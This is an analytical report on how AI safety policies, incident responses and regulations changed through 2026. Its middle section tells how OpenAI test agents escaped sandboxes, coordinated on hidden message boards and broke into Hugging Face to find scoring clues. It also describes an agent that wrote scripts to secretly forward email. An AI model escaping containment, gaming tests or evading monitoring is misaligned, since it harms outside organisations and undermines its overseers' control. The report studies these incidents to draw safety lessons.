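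The last part was a promise to stop training any model that got close to the next level before the safeguards were ready. Unlike the town in the flood example at the start of this report, which could not slow the river, an AI developer can pause for as long as its safeguards need. A company that will really pause does not have to forecast the pace of progress correctly to stay safe, although a wrong forecast will delay its work and cost it money. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. However, a pause controls only the company's own models, and is much less useful if a less careful rival keeps going.

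### Testing less often

Anthropic set its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a buffer large enough that a model that barely triggered the warning would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the danger threshold. Since the company tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that narrowly avoided the warning in one round could not pass the threshold before the next.

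In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late, and said the longer interval would avoid rushed work. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step, and so may have underestimated what it could do. Testing twice a year may well be better than testing every three months if the tests are done more carefully.

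The longer interval uses up more of the buffer, though. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's rough estimate that the effective compute of the world's best model grew 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate:

growth in three months: 35^(1/4) ≈ 2.4 times

growth in six months: 35^(1/2) ≈ 5.9 times

The new interval therefore allowed growth that would use up almost the whole sixfold buffer. If progress ran twice as fast, effective compute would grow 35-fold in six months. The fourfold trigger would not necessarily force an earlier test, because in the 2024 version it no longer counted improvements made after the main training. These growth figures are averages, and a company's models improve in jumps, so the real margin could be larger or smaller.

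The buffer was also less certain than it looked. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish a sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. In 2023 it had expected to test more often at higher levels, perhaps after every doubling of effective compute. A year later it had moved towards less frequent testing, for practical reasons largely unrelated to how fast models were improving.

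### Thresholds that became hard to judge

The October 2024 version also dropped the rule that a model able to copy itself belonged at level 3, and instead added a threshold for AI that could do AI research. A model would cross it by doing all the work of a junior remote researcher, or by speeding up progress enough to fit two years' worth of improvement into one. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold into two, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, and added another for models that could substantially help a state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

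Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could show that a model was below both research thresholds by showing that it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. This shortcut stopped working within a year. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of more than five hours. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

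When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. These trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

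In 2023 Anthropic assumed that it could get a clear answer from a test before the model being tested was out of date. When it could not, it took the cautious step of treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold and added the safeguards, which is how level-3 protection came into force. However, Anthropic had also hoped to use its results to persuade other companies and governments to act, and "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument for doing so.

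### Did "containment" become "security"?

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argues that the 2024 version narrowed one of the policy's original concerns. The 2023 version covered "containment", which included the risks that a model would copy itself out of the company's control and that someone would steal it. According to the commentary, the 2024 version dealt only with security.

In 2023, the examples of containment risks in Anthropic's safety policy were a stolen model that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". By May 2025, the policy instead had security standards meant to protect models from unauthorised access, theft or compromise "by malicious actors". A model that breaks out during a test doesn't fit that description unless the model itself counts as a malicious actor.

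The practical change was smaller. In 2023, Anthropic thought a level-3 model was unlikely to overcome even simple security measures, so nearly all the containment measures it specified for that level were already about theft, as the commentary also acknowledges. The May 2025 version still addressed misbehaving models by requiring Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model crossed AI R&D-4. This document had to identify the main risks from models that pursue their own goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level.

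Still, that requirement applied only once a model could replace a junior researcher, and a model might escape a badly built test environment well before that. The 2024 change therefore required protection against thieves earlier than protection against the model itself. Version 3.0 partly closed this gap by adding a category for "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with access to sensitive systems interferes with how the company trains or uses later models.

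### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and published its own account of which expectations from 2023 had been right:

| What Anthropic expected in 2023 | What it reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Written requirements would make its own staff build safeguards faster | They did, especially the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons |
| Other developers would adopt similar policies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did within months, and laws in California, New York and the EU later drew on the same ideas |
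| Crossing a threshold would create agreement about the risk | It mostly did not, because the test results were ambiguous |
| Governments would act as the dangers became clear | They moved slowly and gave priority to competitiveness and growth |
| Governments would help with safeguards that one company could not build alone | Such help was not in place, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible without it |

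Most of the expectations that failed were about other institutions. Anthropic had assumed that governments and rival companies would respond about as fast as the technology advanced. The adoption of similar policies was a partial success, because companies copied the idea of a framework more readily than they accepted burdensome restrictions.

The new version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still commits Anthropic to the level-3 safeguards, but it only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop theft by states, which the old policy would have required at higher levels. It no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if it can't keep risks acceptably low. It sets out safeguards only for the next level of capability, while the old version covered the next two.

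Anthropic replaced the old commitments with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals with target dates. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from the company's models, including unreleased ones if they pose significant extra risk. Covering unreleased models gives outsiders more warning time.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

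OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two main thresholds, High and Critical, in fields such as hacking and biology. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI thus assumes that the main danger begins with release for models below Critical, and during development for models that reach it.

OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for hacking on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical. OpenAI had less than seven months to move from safeguards for released models to safeguards for models in development. If it had reviewed its safeguards only once a year, that whole period could have fallen between two reviews. Anthropic had 20 months between writing its level-3 rules and needing them.

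That same February, Anthropic made the opposite choice and dropped hacking from version 3.0 of its policy. The older version had listed hacking as a capability under assessment, though not as a formal threshold. Anthropic gave no explanation, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have decided hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers. They may be right, but the AI Security Institute soon recorded one of its largest jumps in hacking ability from an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. Even if a policy tracks progress accurately in the fields it covers, it can miss a threat in a field it leaves out.

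Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from May 2024, has "critical capability levels" that work much like Anthropic's thresholds. In the framework's first version, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Like Anthropic, it assumed that growth in computing power is a usable guide to when a model might become dangerous.

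### The argument over the pause

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, of ways he said the company had fallen short of its stated concern for safety. The list included version 3.0, and Calvin objected that Anthropic had given up its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model.

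Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a public promise to pause and damage the company's reputation. They also argued that a pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, and that a report admitting to high risk would attract less attention. Other companies might now weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return.

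Williams and Freund came to see the new version more favourably because they considered the alternatives worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and stopped while others continued, or kept it and then used an exception to avoid it. Instead, it dropped the promise openly and explained why. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they did not think the public had lost much real protection. Anthropic had also argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force the company to stop.

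Since 2024, the promise had been weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. The main text of that version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct people who thought this commitment was binding.

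Both sides depend on an assumption about what happens when one company stops. If five companies have models that can help someone make a weapon, withdrawing one of them barely reduces the danger. But if each of five companies independently has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of a model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. If one company pauses, that chance falls to 7.8 per cent even if no other company follows. The argument that a lone pause is pointless is therefore stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A defender of version 3.0 could reply that the paused company might have used its lead to make the others safer, but that benefit is harder to estimate.

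The Roadmap gives some early evidence on whether goals without penalties work. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic aimed to have an internal method by January 2027 that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic reported success in October 2026, nearly three months early. But it set the goal and judged the result itself, and the goal helped its products as well as its safety.

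### How could one tell learning from convenience?

A company that never changed its safety policy would be anchored on the assumptions of the year it wrote the policy. But a company that changes a rule whenever the rule becomes expensive does not have much of a policy. Both kinds of change come with reasons, so the reasons alone do not settle which one has occurred. It helps to look at the direction of the changes over several years:

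| Date | Change | Effect on Anthropic's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Six months between full tests instead of three | Looser |
| October 2024 | Safeguards may drop if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| May 2025 | Level-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
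| February 2026 | No implied promise to pause | Looser |
| February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports, including on some unreleased models | Stricter |
| April 2026 | Trustees who help govern the company can request outside review of a Risk Report | Stricter |

Since 2026, Anthropic has taken on more duties to publish and fewer to have safeguards ready before it proceeds. The March 2025 threshold was a stricter rule of the older kind, which required safeguards first, but a year later the security standard attached to it became an industry recommendation. This pattern might have arisen because the company learned that it could not predict the right safeguards, or because it was under pressure from competitors.

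*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* gives some support to the first explanation. Its author, who had no obvious interest in making Anthropic's work easier, at first criticised the 2024 version for abandoning specific security measures. After a discussion, the author decided that fixing the measures in advance would waste effort, because nobody yet knew which would be most useful.

Timing is better evidence of motive, because convenience is a less likely reason for loosening a rule long before it affects the company. Two of Anthropic's changes look worse by this measure. It narrowed the level-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it had to start meeting that standard. It also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold on 24 February 2026, two weeks after saying it was struggling to rule that threshold out. Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold,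 it had to act as if the model had, which here meant writing the affirmative case. However, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same material.

Another check is to apply the old rules to later events and see what they would have required. Anthropic provided a chance to do this in November 2026.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic made several smaller revisions after February. In version 3.1, in April 2026, it explained that the remaining research threshold meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. It also stated that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's August *Risk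 Report* (2026) lists a further update to the research threshold among the changes since the previous report.

In that report Anthropic said that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold, but Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that it seemed to have been crossed.

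On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects as well as one that it has observed.

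Anthropic had a good reason to use a forecast. In the 2 November version of the prospectus, it admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Test scores show how fast research was going when the company built a model, which may be months before anyone analyses the scores. As with the town's flood gates, acting on a forecast gives earlier warning but causes more false alarms.

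The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. According to Zinner, Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the prospectus does not identify those models or include how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

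Under the May 2025 policy, if a model crossed the AI R&D-5 threshold, Anthropic would have needed at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the model, plus an affirmative case about the model's goals. Without that security already in place, it would have had to stop or use the exception in the policy's footnote. Under version 3, it has to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap, such as keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. The two thresholds are not identical, since the newer one requires that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the acceleration. Even so, version 3 replaced a rule that could have stopped the company within nine months with one that did not stop it.

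Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that reproduces his announcement, reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company had also stopped releasing new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It now waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety work.

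Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation, and he wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Critics pointed out that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October and showed no sign of slowing down.

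The delay counts against the view that Anthropic dropped its promise so that it would never have to stop. But it does not replace the promise, because Anthropic chose its length and will decide whether the improvements are good enough to resume. The old policy might not have given outsiders much more to check, since Anthropic never finished defining the level-4 standards. In November the company was considering another policy update to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

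## What did the incidents of 2026 show about how developers test AI agents?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models, including one it never meant to release, could attack software. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that their models had hacked real systems during security tests.

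### What OpenAI assumed

OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where an agent can run programs without affecting anything outside. It did not intend the agents to reach the internet or each other. Some tasks needed extra software, so agents could fetch it from an internal store. In its technical report, OpenAI describes these controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time.

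OpenAI had also removed the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to see what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already using automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests.

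OpenAI's staff knew that agents might try to escape. The Stack reports that Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, told a conference on 1 July that models might try to take control of the computer they run on "in an overzealous fashion". He recommended stronger sandboxes, which he said would make escape much harder but not impossible. OpenAI's mistake was therefore more about whether the isolation would hold, and whether anyone would notice in time if it didn't, than about what agents might attempt.

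### Warnings from May to July

The agents had been getting around their restrictions for two months before the attack:

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving each other notes in the software store | No known response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this activity at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to a test and advised that it did not need to stop |
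| 4–5 July | The store crashed, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, closed the known weakness and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | No response until 19 July |

In July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen agents using it in May. Nobody put the evidence together, as in the earlier example of the three officials who each handled one warning. In June, the on-call staff found the cause of an irregularity and their advice let the work go on, which resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

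By failing to act in May, OpenAI may also have made the threat worse. While the first message board was in use, it was training the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that training sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods, so the model may have learned then the behaviour it used in the attack.

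OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter article on the same day in August. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the article that they "should have".

Almost all the public evidence about these warnings comes from OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, mainly between 7 and 13 July. Their remit did not include the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, but the investigators wrote that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

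By late July the outside group METR had documented dozens of similar incidents involving agents from all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to this kind of incident.

### How fast the agents acted

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which asks them to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents concluded that their own task was impossible and looked for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how OpenAI scored the test.

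Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined the new board and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 recorded actions for 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server early that morning, and about 44 hours later they were downloading the company's source code.

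Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

Hugging Face was also slower than it wanted to be. Several of its security tools picked up signs of the attack, but the company did not connect the signs or treat them as urgent enough. The agents did most of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

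On 19 July an alert led OpenAI staff to discover that agents were attacking the company's own research systems. Staff stopped the tests, and the next day they found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords after the breach. OpenAI therefore connected its agents to the breach only because they had attacked OpenAI too.

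On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to stop the tests after the first alert. Less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI later introduced a rule that staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If that rule had been in force and the alert had reached staff at once, they would have had to pause the tests about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

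Even without that rule, OpenAI had plenty of warning before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents first reached the internet 46 days before the attack, and the June alert came 14 days before it. A response time of five and a half hours would have been fast enough in either case, but OpenAI was slow to recognise that the evidence called for a decision to stop.

### Detection and disclosure

The interval between an incident and its discovery depends on who was looking, and the people affected may have to wait longer still:

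| Incident | First event | Detection, notice or disclosure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July: attack on its servers begins | 13 July: Hugging Face cuts off the agents | 2 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July: OpenAI finds that its agents were involved | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 21 July: OpenAI discloses its role | 10 days |
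| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | April: earliest of the tests | 30 July: Anthropic discloses the breaches | At least 3 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | Access to the portal | Notice to the Australian government | 84 days |

The nine-day figure depends on when the attack began. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction, which starts on 9 July and would make the interval 11 days. The agents spent the first two days using other companies' systems and looking for a way in.

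Nine days is about five times as long as the agents took to get from their first internal data to the source code. At their average pace from 9 to 13 July, they could have taken about 35,000 more actions in that time. A company that checked its test logs once a week could easily have discovered an attack only after it was finished.

The Medicare interval of 84 days measures a different delay. Australia's government can't check the records of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, or warn anyone about an intrusion it hasn't heard of. Better monitoring would help an AI company notice such an incident sooner, but it would not make the company report it. METR's fastest estimate for the doubling of time horizons is 89 days. On that trend, the length of the tasks the best agents could handle would have almost doubled by the time the government learned about an agent's behaviour.

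### Were these ordinary misconfigurations?

Many of the other incidents had a common source. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests overseen by the Israeli security company Irregular, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said the isolation controls were set up incorrectly because of a misunderstanding, the models had not subverted them, and his company fixed the problem the same day.

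This explanation is plausible, and it means the four companies' disclosures are not four independent pieces of evidence. They may mostly show that one contractor made a mistake. But Lahav had an interest in making the problem sound small, and he has published few technical details. Outsiders also don't know what warnings his company or its clients had beforehand, so there isn't enough evidence to call these cases anchoring.

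Some security specialists take a similar view of OpenAI's case. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the main lessons are old, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code and limiting what each password can unlock. Jason Keirstead, a security executive, told The Stack that the agents had not needed direct access to the software store, and that a high-security test would normally make outgoing connections physically impossible.

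These criticisms help explain how the agents got out, but not why OpenAI let a test continue after the June alert or restarted testing in July, two days after finding that an intruder had controlled the store. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on gaps in monitoring and governance.

Capable agents also make ordinary mistakes more dangerous. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. Suppose that rate applied to every run in a badly isolated test, and that the runs were independent. The chance of at least one unauthorised action in 20 runs would be:

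1 − (112/122)²⁰ ≈ 82 per cent

The 8 per cent figure comes from a brief news report and may not apply to other models or tests. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and with that many, even a much lower rate would make trouble likely. A configuration error that would have been harmless with older models can now lead to a breach.

### Does OpenAI's case meet the test for anchoring?

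OpenAI meets the first three conditions set out at the start of this report. Its safety framework shows that it expected the danger from most models to begin with release, and its choice of where to run monitors reflected this. The evidence that it trusted the sandbox is weaker, because the fullest account of that trust dates from after the attack. OpenAI had contrary evidence from May onwards. In early July it fixed the weakness that agents had just used but did not add monitoring of the tests, and agents were back on the internet within a day or so of the restart.

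The fourth condition is less certain, but anchoring and poor communication between teams probably explain much of the delay. OpenAI had some bad luck, because the sandbox relied on software with flaws that nobody had reported. Pressure to finish testing may also have encouraged staff to restart quickly. But neither explains why nobody connected the May observations with the June alert, and monitoring the tests would not have required knowing about the flaws in advance.

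Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The technical report lists the important events in order and leaves out whatever other alerts staff dealt with in those weeks. OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors using examples from the incident, so they would probably do less well against unfamiliar behaviour.

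### What changed after July

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It now requires its reasoning monitors on all training and tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It has also written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. To make agents less likely to cheat, it is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

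Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

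In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October in new offline environments, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. Before July, OpenAI had tested its sandbox and then relied on it, but it now uses its strongest models to look for ways out.

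Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

### Warnings or harm?

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI responded to warnings with narrow repairs. It paused training and extended its monitoring only after its agents had harmed another company. Anthropic disclosed its own cases nine days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's incident may have led Anthropic to look harder at its records, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

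Since then, OpenAI has sometimes acted before anyone was hurt. It paused training in September over a limited escape and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. It also disclosed a near miss on 18 November. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

OpenAI made these decisions under unusual pressure. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that 15 state attorneys general had demanded more details of the July attack and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It is too early to know whether the company will take small warnings as seriously once the pressure fades. One of the people who investigated the July attack wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was a major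 warning and might be the last.

Outside reviewers are still finding weaknesses. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

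## How have governments revised laws and cyber defences as AI changed?

When the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, the best-known language model was GPT-3. By August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine the developers of such models, METR could no longer reliably measure the time horizons of the best ones. Governments can also act much faster. In June 2026 a letter from American officials led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models worldwide in a single evening, and the officials reversed the decision less than three weeks later.

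### A European law built around uses

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Developers of systems for high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, would have had to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most other uses would have carried few or no duties. The EU regulates lifts and toys in much the same way, because the maker knows what the product is for and can test it for that purpose.

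Language models do not fit this scheme well. OpenAI could not list everything people might do with GPT-3, and a company that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 could not inspect how OpenAI had trained the model. The proposal was based on the assumption that regulators could wait until someone chose a use before considering the danger. GPT-3 had been available to some developers since 2020, which was already evidence against this assumption.

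EU governments began adding text on general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The European Parliament added duties for the developers of large models in June 2023. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation instead, partly to protect their own AI companies, but the final agreement in December 2023 kept binding rules. The EU had corrected its original assumption in under three years, before the law took effect in August 2024.

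Under the final law, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the most serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). GPT-4 was one of the few models thought to have passed that level by the end of 2023.

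The EU kept to its timetable for these models but postponed other duties:

| Part of the law | Original date | Date after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission can enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
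| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The National Law Review reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show they complied. Lawmakers had overestimated how fast their own institutions would work, which is a different mistake from misjudging AI. Companies had also lobbied for more time, so the unfinished standards may not fully explain the postponement.

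If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, postponing the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months does less harm than the same delay would for the most capable models. But some employers already use AI to sort job applications, and applicants whom a faulty tool rejects in 2027 will have less protection than lawmakers originally intended.

### Why is training compute an imperfect threshold?

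A threshold based on computing power is convenient because developers can estimate the figure before training starts and regulators do not have to run tests. It worked fairly well as a guide to a model's ability while developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more data. But since late 2024, developers have also improved results by letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, checks its steps and tries other approaches before it answers.

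A rough calculation shows why the European threshold does not register this. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Using it takes about two. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens:

training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

an answer of 500 tokens: 2 × 10¹¹ × 500 = 10¹⁴ FLOP

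an answer of 50,000 tokens: 2 × 10¹¹ × 50,000 = 10¹⁶ FLOP

The longer answer takes 100 times as much computing, and may solve a problem that the shorter one could not. But people would have to request 600 million such answers to match the computing used in the training run. The law counts only computing that improves a model before its release, so this model stays under 10²⁵ FLOP however long its answers are.

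Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that testers can underestimate a model's hacking ability if they limit how many tokens it uses. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the same model solved the sixth on every attempt. On longer simulated attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably keep improving with more.

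Better training methods also weaken the threshold. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer in 2026 could use about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. As spending on training grows, more developers also pass the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many ordinary large models and still miss a dangerous small one.

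European lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its test results or number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. Long reasoning also tends to help most when the underlying model is already strong, so training compute remains a useful first filter. Regulators would be anchoring on the threshold if they relied on it alone after seeing smaller models do the same dangerous things as larger ones.

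### American rules from 2023 to 2026

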